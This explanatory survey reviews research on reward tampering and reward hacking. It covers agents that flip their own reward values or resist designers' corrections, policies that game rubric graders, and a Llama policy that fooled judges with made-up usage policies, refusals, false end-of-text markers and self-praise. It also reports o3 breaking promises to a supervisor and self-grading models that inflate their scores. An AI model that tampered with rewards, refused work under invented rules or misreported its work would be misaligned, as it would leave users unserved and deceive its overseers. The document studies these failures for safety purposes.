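They tested the remedy on a grid of 4 by 3 squares. Money is one step north of the agent's starting square, a stethoscope is one step south, the father is one step west, and the mother is two steps east. Money is worth 10 under the banker function, the stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor function, and each turn reduces the reward by 0.1. A standard agent gives both functions equal weight until it visits a parent, and the first parent it visits determines its reward function. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to walk to the mother, so the correct function is always the one she would name. The table shows the value of each agent's best policy.

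| What the agents know at the start | Standard agent, by its own reckoning | Standard agent, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both agree, either answer equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent walks to the mother to hear an answer it already knows, because only her actual reply can set its reward to banker. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money. When both parents would say doctor, the standard agent asks neither. While it stays uncertain, the money counts at half value, so it can earn 5 minus the penalty for one step. An answer would make the money worth nothing. In the third row, the standard agent asks the father because he is closer, and half the time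 he contradicts the mother.

These results illustrate the theory but provide little evidence of how often larger systems would behave this way. The agents had only 36 states to learn about, and Q-learning, a standard method for estimating the value of each action, could find nearly optimal behaviour. The comparison also favours the counterfactual agent because the mother is right by definition. In a real application, someone has to choose the default policy, and a bad choice gives the agent a bad reward that it can't influence.

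Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs, so designers who want an uninfluenceable process have to settle a great deal beforehand. This conflicts with the main reason to collect feedback during training, which is to let people correct mistakes they didn't foresee.

### Incentives as paths in a diagram

The definitions above can be used to determine whether an agent can steer its reward function, but not how. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2019) show how using *causal influence diagrams*, graphs in which squares stand for the agent's decisions, circles for events and diamonds for the rewards it maximises. Solid arrows show causal effects, and dotted arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it decides.

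An agent can influence only what lies downstream of its actions, and it has an incentive to do so only if a reward lies further downstream. Everitt and Hutter therefore look for a directed path from an action, through some node X, to a reward. If every path from X to a reward passes through the agent's own later actions, the agent may have an incentive to make X more informative, which is usually harmless. If some path from X to a reward avoids those actions, the agent may have an incentive to control X. When X is part of the process that computes the reward, an incentive to control X is an incentive to tamper.

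*Reward tampering* means changing the process that computes the reward. Everitt and Hutter distinguish it from *reward gaming*, which exploits a mistake in that process without changing it. The closing line in the fire example is reward gaming. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) draws this case as a graph too, with an unwanted arrow from features such as a reply's length to the predicted reward. Removing that arrow requires a better reward model. The designs Everitt and Hutter examine address tampering, and most would not correct a grader's preference for closing lines.

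### Tampering with the reward function

In the running example, an agent moves objects around a grid and gets +1 for each diamond in a goal area and −1 for each rock. Two squares hold these values, and stepping on either square flips the sign of its value. If the goal area has room for one diamond and one rock, the agent can earn 1 without changing these values by delivering only the diamond. If it flips the value for rocks and delivers both objects, it earns 2. The diagram has a path from the agent's first action to the stored values and from there to all later rewards.

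*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a general version for an agent with a "rewire" action that sets every later reward to one fixed amount. If that amount exceeds any reward available by legitimate means, the best policy takes the action. The proof depends almost entirely on the assumption that the fixed amount is higher. Everitt and Hutter point out that an agent whose reward function already gives every state the maximum has nothing to gain from changing it.

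Their remedy is *current-reward optimisation*. At each step the agent predicts where its possible plans would lead and scores those predictions with its current reward function. Later changes to the reward function then don't affect the rewards the agent is maximising, so a delivered rock still scores −1 under a plan that flips the value for rocks. For this to work, the agent must be able to apply the reward function to situations it hasn't visited. An agent that only learned to predict rewards from those it had received would, after stepping on the squares a few times by accident, correctly predict that tampering increases its reward.

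An indirect path remains, because a changed reward function would change what the agent does later, and its later actions affect the outcomes it cares about now. Everitt and Hutter describe two ways of handling this, and each has a cost:

- A *TI-aware* agent (TI stands for time inconsistency) takes the later change into account. It has a reason to protect its reward function from accidents and attackers, but also from the designers who want to correct it.
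- A *TI-unaware* agent plans as though its present reward function will govern all its future actions. In the diagram of its beliefs, the dotted arrow from the future reward function to the future action is irrelevant, and removing it cuts the last path. The agent doesn't resist correction, but it doesn't protect the possibility of correction either.

Everitt and Hutter describe a TI-unaware agent that can start a diamond-making process nobody can stop. The agent may be able to predict that the user will want production to end after a million diamonds and will change its reward function then, but it starts the process anyway because its present reward function counts diamonds. It would also walk across the square that flips its own reward if the shortest route went through it. The argument that the agent has no incentive to tamper also assumes that the reward function doesn't directly affect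 the outside world. That assumption fails when other agents read the reward function and respond to it.

A designer may get either type without choosing it. SARSA, a learning algorithm that updates on the action the agent actually takes next, may naturally be TI-aware. Q-learning, which assumes the agent will take the next action it currently estimates to be best, may naturally be TI-unaware.

### Tampering with the feedback

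When people train the reward function as the agent works, the agent's actions can influence their feedback, which changes the reward function and therefore the reward. Everitt and Hutter add an expert and a fool to the grid. The user is equally likely to want or not want diamonds, and the same is true of rocks. The expert truthfully tells the agent whether the user wants each, while the fool approves of everything. If there is room for one diamond and one rock, an agent that asks the expert earns 1 on average, since it delivers only what the user wants. An agent that asks the fool delivers both and always records a reward of 2, but the average value to the user is 0. One of their more realistic examples is a social network that gradually changes its users until they like what it serves.

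Current-reward optimisation helps only in its TI-unaware form. If the expert and the fool chase the agent around the grid, a TI-aware agent runs from both, since either could change its current aims. A TI-unaware agent does not run, because future feedback does not affect the rewards it uses to evaluate its plans. But it also has no reason to look for the expert. It may wander until it meets one of the two by chance, so designers need to make good feedback much more likely than bad. They also need a reward model accurate enough to score any plan that would cut off further feedback low.

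*Uninfluenceable reward modelling* removes the causal path from feedback to reward. The reward depends directly on what the user really wants, which the agent never observes and has to infer. Feedback only gives the agent information about what the user wants, so the agent has a reason to seek out the expert. If it knows that the fool approves of everything, it learns nothing from his approval.

The difficulty is now in the inference, because someone has to specify how likely each piece of feedback is for each thing the user might want, including feedback that the agent has distorted. The agent can't learn these probabilities from data, since the data never include what the user truly wants. If the specification treats the fool as sincere, the agent will believe him when they meet, although it has no reason to prefer him to the expert.

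*Counterfactual reward modelling* applies the envelope idea to feedback. The agent uses its observations to infer what the user wants, simulates the feedback the user would have given if the agent had followed a safe policy, and maximises the reward function that this feedback would have produced. This removes the arrow from actual feedback to the reward function. The designer must supply a safe policy and a model good enough to simulate the feedback. A safe policy may also never reach the situations where feedback would be most useful. Decoupled approval, a later proposal, instead collects feedback on an action other than the one the agent takes.

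### Tampering with the inputs

An agent can also falsify the reward function's inputs without tampering with the function or its training. In Everitt and Hutter's example, a robot glues a picture in front of its camera so that the task appears complete. The robot's action affects the reward by changing the observation.

The proposed design computes the reward from the agent's belief about the state of the world, which draws on its earlier observations and actions, instead of from the current camera image. Observations therefore no longer affect the reward directly. A robot that remembers gluing up the picture doesn't conclude from the image that the room is tidy. The agent could still gain reward by corrupting the model it uses to form beliefs, so the design evaluates future beliefs using the agent's current model.

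The protection depends on how good that model is, and the reward function has to take the agent's internal representation of the world as input. For a large neural network, this would mean replacing an input that the designers can inspect with a long list of numbers whose meaning they mostly don't know.

### From incentives to training

If a diagram is correct and contains no path that would create an incentive to tamper, tampering can't raise the expected reward. The presence of such a path shows only that tampering would be worthwhile under some set of probabilities and rewards consistent with the diagram, which may not be the actual ones. Everitt and Hutter therefore say only that standard agents "may" have such an incentive. An agent without this incentive can still tamper by accident, as the TI-unaware agent does when it takes a short cut across the wrong square.

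*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls this kind of analysis descriptive and notes that an incentive affects behaviour only if it enters the agent's decision problem. In typical language model training, whether it does depends on which consequences the update counts. A reply that makes a future grader more lenient gets no extra credit for doing so, so this training resembles the TI-unaware design with respect to later graders. When a coding agent can edit the tests before they run, however, the edit raises the score for the same attempt, and the update reinforces it. Drift is possible even when the update gives no credit for influencing later graders. For example, if misleading replies persuade the raters, the next reward model will give misleading replies higher rewards.

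Everitt and Hutter study incentives because they expect incentives to predict behaviour best in the limit of very capable agents, but they acknowledge that actual behaviour also depends on the training algorithm, the data and the random seed. Armstrong and colleagues likewise prove results about policies that already maximise the reward. A training run has to find such a policy first, and it can reinforce only what the policy produces along the way. In a run the size of R1-Zero's, with about 5.3 million replies, a form of tampering with a constant probability of one in a million per reply would occur about five times. At one in a billion, the chance of it occurring even once would be about 0.5%, however large the reward for it.

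## Rewards from model graders and rubrics

A model grader makes mistakes on ordinary answers from the first step of training. When Mahmoud and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as a grader of science answers, it wrongly credited about one criterion in five on answers from a policy that had not yet trained against any grader. A policy will run into errors this common simply by answering questions, whereas it may never come across a rare way of tampering with the reward.

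### One grading step

For each reply, the grader receives the user's prompt, the reply and a rubric written for that prompt. It returns a short explanation and a yes or no for every criterion, and a program combines these judgments into a reward:

$$R=\frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\,g_k+\sum_{k:\,w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the grader judges that the criterion holds and 0 if not. Weights are positive for desirable features, which earn reward when present, and negative for undesirable features, which earn reward when absent. The result is always between 0 and 1.

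Suppose a developer writes the following rubric for summaries of the report on the factory fire. The numbers are again invented.

| Criterion | Weight | First summary | Second summary, graded correctly | Second summary, with one error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States that someone had switched off the sprinklers | 5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Covers the cause, the emergency response and the damage | 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
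| Uses plain language | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Contradicts the report | −3 | No | No | No |
| **Reward** | | 0.75 | 0.58 | 1.00 |

If the grader applies the rubric correctly, the first summary gets the higher reward. But the second summary has a line about the chapter on fire-safety equipment, which the grader may mistakenly count as a statement about the sprinklers. That one error raises the second summary's reward from 0.58 to 1.00, so training favours it even though it leaves out the central finding.

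### Weak and strong graders

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. For each subject, they did two runs that differed only in the grader. One used GPT-4o-mini, and the other used GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger open model from OpenAI. As the reference measure, a panel of three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) applied the same rubrics to the same answers.

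Before training, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both subjects. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. It gave undeserved credit more often than it withheld deserved credit, and in science it did so more than four times as often.

To find out how much of a policy's progress was real, the researchers looked only at the credit it had just gained. Every 25 training steps, they graded the policy's answers to 300 test prompts and calculated an *exploitation rate*:

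$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

The sums run over every criterion of every test prompt, and $w$ is the criterion's weight. $N$ is 1 if the training grader credits the criterion now but did not at the previous check. $J$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it. A rate of 40% means the panel unanimously rejects 40% of the newly credited weight.

With the weak grader, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. When larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on medicine with the weak grader, their rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

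The starting rates mostly reflect the weak grader's ordinary errors, since the policy had learned little by the first check. The later rise in these rates is better evidence of exploitation. The policy may be collecting more undeserved credit, but it may also be running out of criteria it can really meet, which would raise the undeserved share of the remaining credit. Both probably contributed, because the panel's score stopped improving partway through while the training reward kept rising.

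A separate benchmark suggests that the weak-grader policy did get worse late in training. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. By the scores in the paper's table, it lost about a fifth of its gain, though the figure in the paper's text is a quarter. The strong-grader policy reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still at 0.316 at step 450. The weak-grader policy still ended better than it started, so its reward carried some information about quality along with its errors.

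The panel is also fallible. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the graders with medical and science experts on macro-F1, a measure of classification accuracy where 100 is perfect. The panel members scored between 79 and 81. The strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 80, and the weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The panel therefore appears more accurate than the weak grader, but not clearly more accurate than the strong one. Some of the 15% to 28% of new credit that it rejected in the strong-grader runs may have been deserved.

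### How graders give undeserved credit

The researchers collected 53,447 cases in which the training grader credited a criterion that the whole panel rejected. They asked GPT-5.4 to describe the structure of each mistake and sorted the descriptions into three types:

- *Partial compound* (36.0% of cases). The criterion requires several things and the grader accepts some of them. A summary that covers the cause of the fire and the damage, but not the emergency response, gets full credit for covering all three.
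- *Implicit as explicit* (34.6%). The reply never makes the required statement, and the grader infers it from context or accepts a claim without the explanation that should accompany it.
- *Imprecise verification* (29.4%). The grader accepts a related idea or a mention of the general topic, as with the line about fire-safety equipment.

The grading instructions already required every part of a compound criterion, except items listed only as examples. Partial credit was still the most common error, so a clear instruction evidently does not prevent it. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and changed little during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors come more from the task of checking rubrics than from the weaknesses of a particular model. That is plausible, but language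 models also wrote and sorted the error descriptions, which could make the two mixes look more alike than they are.

These errors all give the reward to incomplete attempts at the right answer, which helps explain why the policy finds them so easily. A reply that meets half of a criterion is usually easier to write than one that meets all of it, and it doesn't require a strange or deceptive strategy.

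### A warning sign from the policy's own probabilities

Running three large models on every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a check that uses only the policy. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sampled ten replies to each test prompt. They then compared how probable those replies were with and without the rubric:

$$\Delta=\operatorname{mean}\left[\ell_{\text{without}}(o)-\ell_{\text{with}}(o)\right]$$

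Here $o$ is a reply that the policy wrote with the rubric in view, and each $\ell$ is the average log-probability of its tokens. Δ, the *self-internalisation gap*, is normally negative and approaches zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would have written with it.

The check depends on the policy already being able to follow a rubric in its instructions. The untrained model could do this, since the panel gave it 0.75 with the medical rubrics in its instructions and 0.25 without them. Training with the weak grader never raised its score without the rubrics above 0.38. Replies written with the rubric therefore provide a high and fairly stable standard for measuring the policy's ordinary replies.

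Within each run, the correlation between the gap and the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. Two curves that both rise for most of a run will correlate strongly anyway, so comparing when they peak is a stricter test. In every run, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score, while the weak graders' rewards did not indicate when to stop training. Stopping at the gap's peak improved the result only slightly, however. In the medical runs with the weak grader, the panel's score was at most 0.13% below its best at that point, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% below at the training reward's peak.

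### Accurate grading of an incomplete rubric

The failures described so far occur when a grader misapplies its rubric. A policy can also exploit what the rubric leaves out, and a more accurate grader can't prevent that. The rubric for the fire report has no criterion for length, so a ten-page summary that meets every criterion still earns 1.00.

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this problem in the medical run with the strong grader. They had the three panel models compare the trained policy's answers with those of the original model, once with the rubric and once without it. With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. The ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained policy had lost ground:

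| Quality | Original model | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The rubrics' weighting may explain this. About 90% of the weight rewarded a reply for including something, such as a particular fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor. Less than 9% depended on the absence of errors or other faults. During training, the share of "contains" criteria that the policy satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoids" criteria fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, which a policy can add to almost any medical answer, rose from 26% to 60%. The average reply grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

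An imbalance like this is hard to avoid because a rubric writer can list the facts a good answer should include, but not every false or irrelevant thing a bad one might. The longer replies also contained more incorrect claims. The share of claims that were wrong did not clearly rise with "contains" scores, so the longer replies may have had more errors only because they made more claims.

The judges' instructions weaken this evidence. The judges had to pay special attention to factual errors and score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate reply. This standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it favours the original model's shorter answers. No doctors or patients took part in this comparison. The researchers also did not train on a rebalanced rubric, which would have tested whether the weights caused the decline.

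Using the strong grader instead of the weak one still helped, reducing the decline in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Even in the science run with the strong grader, the trained policy won only 37.6% of the comparisons judged without a rubric. A developer who checked such a policy with a better grader and the same rubric would see the improvement on the rubric but miss the decline in overall quality.

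### Judges that reason before scoring

A grader can also write out its reasoning before it gives a score. Liu and colleagues, at Meta and Yale, tested whether this makes the grader harder to exploit. As in the 2022 experiments on overoptimisation, they used a model's scores as a stand-in for true quality. This "gold-standard" judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored replies from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges from the Qwen3 family of open models on its scores, then trained policies against those judges for up to 1,200 steps.

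Some of the smaller judges learned to output a score immediately. Others first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and scores, and were then trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the gold judge's. The main 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge wrote almost 1,000 tokens before each score.

Every policy that trained against a judge without reasoning ended up with high training rewards and poor scores from the gold judge. With larger judges, the gold judge's scores peaked higher and declined later, but they still declined with the largest, which had 14 billion parameters. The policies that trained against the reasoning judges kept improving according to the gold judge too, but reading their replies showed that this was not the success it appeared to be.

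In one example, the user asked for at least 350 words on habits to change to become successful. The policy, based on Llama-3.1-8B, replied that platform rules did not allow it to write text of any kind. It added a line marking the end of its response, then wrote that the reply had correctly refused the request and given a clear reason. It then made up a usage policy that banned essays, personal development plans and questions about which habits to change. The researchers found the same strategy throughout the 100 examples they inspected.

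The reply does nothing for the user, but it resembles a proper refusal of a forbidden request, which a judge has reason to reward. The invented policy makes the request appear forbidden. The researchers rewrote the judge's instructions several times and added rules aimed at this pattern, but the gold judge still failed to detect it.

The strategy also worked on a judge not used in training. In the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 served as the judge, comparing each model's replies with those of a baseline model. On creative writing, the Llama policy beat the baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 90% of the time. That placed it above Gemini 2.5 and just below OpenAI's o3, both far more capable models. It scored only 39% on the benchmark's hard prompts. Policies based on two other models did not do as well, so the strategy's success depended partly on the starting model.

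Policies can also exploit judges that compare two replies. A Llama policy trained against a reasoning judge of this kind scored 91% on creative writing and 86% on hard prompts. It inserted false end-of-text markers, praised its own replies and invented extra requirements that its reply met. GPT-4.1 tended to mistake those requirements for the user's and mark the other reply down for missing them.

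This result also limits what we can conclude from the strong-grader runs of Mahmoud and colleagues. Their strong grader was the same model as the gold judge here, and their runs ended before 500 steps. The Llama policy's scores did not rise sharply until somewhere between 700 and 1,000 steps. Steps in the two experiments are not directly comparable because the prompts, grading formats and training settings differed, but a stable exploitation rate in a short run is weak evidence that a grader will resist exploitation in a long one.

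### Why agreement on a test set did not predict this

Before training any policies, Liu and colleagues measured how closely each judge's scores matched the gold judge's on 738 examples. The table shows this agreement on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance level.

| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | How its policies did with the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Poor scores by the end of training |
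| The same, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Poor scores by the end of training |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Poor scores by the end of training |
| 4 billion, reasoning imitated from the gold judge | 85.9 | High scores |
| 8 billion, reasoning imitated from the gold judge | 89.3 | High scores |

Training with the judge that had the highest agreement in this table produced policies that the gold judge scored poorly, while training with the judge that had the lowest agreement produced policies that the gold judge scored highly. One reason is that the test examples were written by ordinary language models and came from the same collection as the judges' training data. Agreement on such replies is weak evidence of how a judge will respond to an invented usage policy, which ordinary models almost never write.

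Rare grading errors matter much more in training than in a test. Suppose a judge is accurate except that it gives the top score to a pattern found in one reply out of 100,000. A test set of 738 replies would have less than a 1% chance of including the pattern, and a single example would barely change the average score. A training run of 1,200 steps with at least 1,024 replies per step produces more than a million replies, so the pattern would appear about a dozen times even if training did not make it more common. Each appearance would receive a large advantage, which would make the pattern more likely in later replies.

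That explains why policies fool their own judge, but not why some of them also fooled the gold judge. A judge trained to reproduce the gold judge's reasoning probably also acquires its weaknesses, so the same tricks work on both. The judges that learned to reason without imitation fit this explanation, since the replies that fooled them did not fool the gold judge. Liu and colleagues showed that imitation was important but did not directly test whether the judges shared particular weaknesses.

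For a developer, the second outcome is worse, because no falling score gives a warning and only someone who reads the replies will notice.

### When hacking begins

In ordinary training, nobody knows in advance which errors in the reward a policy will find, so it is hard to explain why it finds some sooner than others. In their environment, CHERRL, Wang and colleagues add the bias themselves, so they can compare how soon a policy finds different biases. In their main experiments, they added a bonus of 0.5 for a chosen feature, which was either particular words, phrases of blessing, explicit self-praise or a specific output format. They tested each feature on instruction-following tasks and health questions, with a 4-billion-parameter policy.

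They dated the start of hacking to the first step at which the gap between the biased reward and the ordinary judge's score was large and the feature appeared often in high-scoring replies. Because the date depends on the thresholds for "large" and "often", they tried 12 combinations and took the most common result.

Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. The policy never learned to use the blessing phrases in the instruction-following tasks or the special format in the health questions. Wang and colleagues suspect that it produced these features too rarely for training to reinforce them.

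For the other six runs, they compared the starting date with an *odds ratio* from the first 60 steps, which is above 1 if the feature was more common in successful replies than in unsuccessful ones, and below 1 if it was less common. For example, if 20% of successful replies and 32% of unsuccessful ones contained self-praise, the odds would be 0.25 and 0.47, for a ratio of about 0.53.

| Tasks | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
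|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instruction following | Output format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

Within each set of tasks, a lower ratio goes with a later start. This may be because the reward formula gives every reply with the feature the same bonus, and if those replies are otherwise worse, their lower quality cancels part of it. The feature then has little advantage until the policy learns to add it to good replies. In the fire example, a closing line that appeared mostly in poor summaries would spread more slowly than one that appeared mostly in good ones.

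Six runs with one small policy can't establish a general rule. The pattern also holds less well across the two sets of tasks, where the highest odds ratio doesn't coincide with the earliest start. The blessing phrases took hold at step 68, so training may already have been reinforcing them during the 60 steps used to calculate the ratio. How often a feature appears at the start of training should also matter, and the odds ratio doesn't measure that.

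Once hacking starts, how fast a feature spreads seems to depend on how easily the policy can produce it. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained policy for each feature, it succeeded at least 95% of the time with the words, the blessings and the self-praise, but only 66% of the time with the format. The format also spread slowest in training, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of replies whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. Larger bonuses made hacking start sooner but did not change the order in which the features took hold.

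Rewarding self-praise reduced performance the most. On HealthBench, the original policy scored 42.8, a policy trained without added bias scored 47.4, and the one rewarded for self-praise scored 36.1. The corresponding scores on an instruction-following benchmark were 31.7, 33.3 and 23.7. On Arena-Hard, however, the self-praising policy from the instruction-following run scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the one trained without added bias. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Arena-Hard judge shares some of the preferences that the policy had learned to satisfy.

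Developers can miss reward hacking that starts late. A check at step 400 would have found nothing wrong in either self-praise run, but the model was hacking the reward in both by step 480.

### Do policies represent the grader?

A policy can exploit a grader without representing it, but it could also learn what graders tend to reward and adjust its behaviour accordingly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research call this *reward-seeking*. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and conditions its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards.

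Reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. A model may skip difficult software tests out of habit, which is hacking without reward-seeking. When the grader accurately rewards what developers want, a reward-seeking model may behave exactly as they want, so ordinary observation can't identify it as a reward-seeker.

The experiment separates them by changing what the model believes. The researchers write large numbers of fictitious articles, papers and textbook passages in which a grader prefers one thing and another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. They train one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, they define the difference in behaviour as

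$$\text{grader gap}=p_1-p_2$$

Here $p_1$ is how often the first copy shows a given behaviour rather than its opposite, after training on documents in which the grader prefers that behaviour and the other authority prefers the opposite. $p_2$ is the same rate for the second copy, which is trained on documents with the two preferences swapped. The gap is positive if the model follows the grader and negative if it follows the other authority. Two copies are needed because mentioning a behaviour often in the documents may make it more common, regardless of who is said to prefer it. That effect should be similar in both copies, so it should largely cancel out in the gap.

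The researchers applied the method to several stages of a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
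|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model was more honest than the early model when the documents said that honesty would be rewarded. It could therefore have looked better than the early model on an honesty test if it expected a grader to score honesty. The gap also grew on average across 14 coding evaluations, where the model chose between harmless style options, such as two ways of writing a loop. Gaps between authorities other than the grader stayed comparatively flat, so the model was not just becoming more responsive to authority in general.

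The absolute rates deserve less weight than the gaps, because both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking in the early model to well below its usual level, probably by drawing attention to honesty. To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of GPT-OSS-120B, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. In a test with short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority each time. The researchers also measured a version of the same model that Redwood Research had trained to hack its rewards. Its average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

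A model's written reasoning is a less reliable guide. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 mentioned graders in 30% to 32% of cases but acted to satisfy one in 39% to 42%. Højmark and colleagues also stress that reward-seeking depends on context, so a model may try to satisfy graders in coding tasks that resemble its training but not in ordinary conversation.

Most of this evidence concerns rewards based on tests, not model graders. The fictitious documents described a grader for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, most of the evaluations involved code, and the reward-hacking version of GPT-OSS-120B had learned to cheat on tests. An August 2026 study by Qi and colleagues at Anthropic has the same limitation. They deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus in the worst automatically graded environments they could find. It cheated freely on benchmark-like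 tasks but did no worse than the regular model on alignment tests that had nothing to do with grading. When the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible, it did things it otherwise refused to do.

There is less evidence about model graders. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic taught a language model about exploitable errors in reward models and then trained it to exploit them, to see whether auditors could uncover a hidden objective. They built this model on purpose, so their result doesn't show that one like it would develop in ordinary training on a rubric.

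The Llama policy that praised its own refusals wrote notes that read as if they were meant for a grader. It may have learned to represent a grader, or training may only have reinforced wording that happened to earn high scores. One test would be to give two copies of such a policy opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards and see whether the refusals change. The result would affect the choice of remedy, because a penalty for invented usage policies should suppress a fixed habit, but a policy that tracks its grader could switch to something else that the grader overrates.

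## Rewards from the policy's own reports, confidence and agreement

A policy that grades itself can raise its reward without improving, just by reporting a higher score, whereas a policy trained against a separate grader has to find something the grader overrates. Rewards based on the policy's confidence, or on agreement among its answers, are harder to manipulate, but they can also rise while quality falls, because training changes confidence and agreement as well as the answers themselves. Developers still have good reason to try these rewards, since in short runs some have improved policies nearly as much as rewards based on correct answers did.

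### Self-grades

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, use the word *wireheading* for manipulating the measurement of a reward instead of doing the task. They prove a lemma about when this pays. Their agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 that depends on what it observes, while its designers care about the true state of the world. The lemma assumes that:

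- one action always brings an expected reward of 1, whatever the true state;
- every action that affects the observations only by doing the task brings an expected reward of at most $r_{\text{task}}$, which is less than 1;
- the manipulating action is available in every state.

An agent that always manipulates earns $1/(1-\gamma)$ in total, where $\gamma$ is the discount on each later step. An agent that works on the task for one step and then acts as well as it can earns at most $r_{\text{task}}+\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The difference is

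$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\left(r_{\text{task}}+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)=1-r_{\text{task}}>0$$

so manipulation pays more at every step, however much or little the agent values the future.

The assumptions already contain most of this conclusion, but a self-grading language model meets them almost literally. Its action is a reply together with a grade, the grade is the reward, and it can always write the top grade. The lemma therefore predicts inflated grades, but not bad work. Nonsense with a grade of 1 earns exactly as much as excellent work with a grade of 1, so the reward no longer gives the policy any incentive to write a good reply.

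Africa and Ting tested this with two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, under three conditions:

- *Control*: the reward is an external score, and the policy gives no grade.
- *Honest*: the policy grades its answer, but the reward is still the external score.
- *Selfgrade*: the policy's grade is the reward.

The tasks were single-digit arithmetic, judging whether a film review is positive or negative, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples.

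On summarisation, Llama's reward in the selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was near 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. Grade inflation, the average grade minus the average accuracy, was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and 0.55 when the reward did not depend on it.

"Accuracy" here is a ROUGE score, which measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with that of a reference summary. A good sentence may share few words with the reference, so the 0.55 probably exaggerates the policy's overconfidence. This problem affects both conditions, so the gap of 0.37 between them is more informative, although part of the gap comes from worse summaries rather than higher grades.

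The effect was smaller where the right answer was clearer. Inflation on film reviews was about 0.20 in the selfgrade condition, and in the honest condition it was near zero or negative for both reviews and arithmetic. Mistral's accuracy on arithmetic stayed at 0.75 while it inflated its grades, which is consistent with the lemma, since the lemma does not cover the quality of the work.

Keeping the grade out of the reward removed the incentive to inflate it, but gave the policy no incentive to grade accurately. In the honest condition, a given answer earns the same reward whatever grade follows it, so on average the update doesn't push the grade up or down. Any overconfidence the model started with can therefore survive. Africa and Ting add that a more capable model might inflate the grade even when it doesn't affect the reward, if the model recognised that people use such grades to decide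 whether to deploy it.

The experiment covers only two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, three tasks and a form of manipulation that requires outputting just a single number. Larger models might not inflate their grades, or might do it less obviously.

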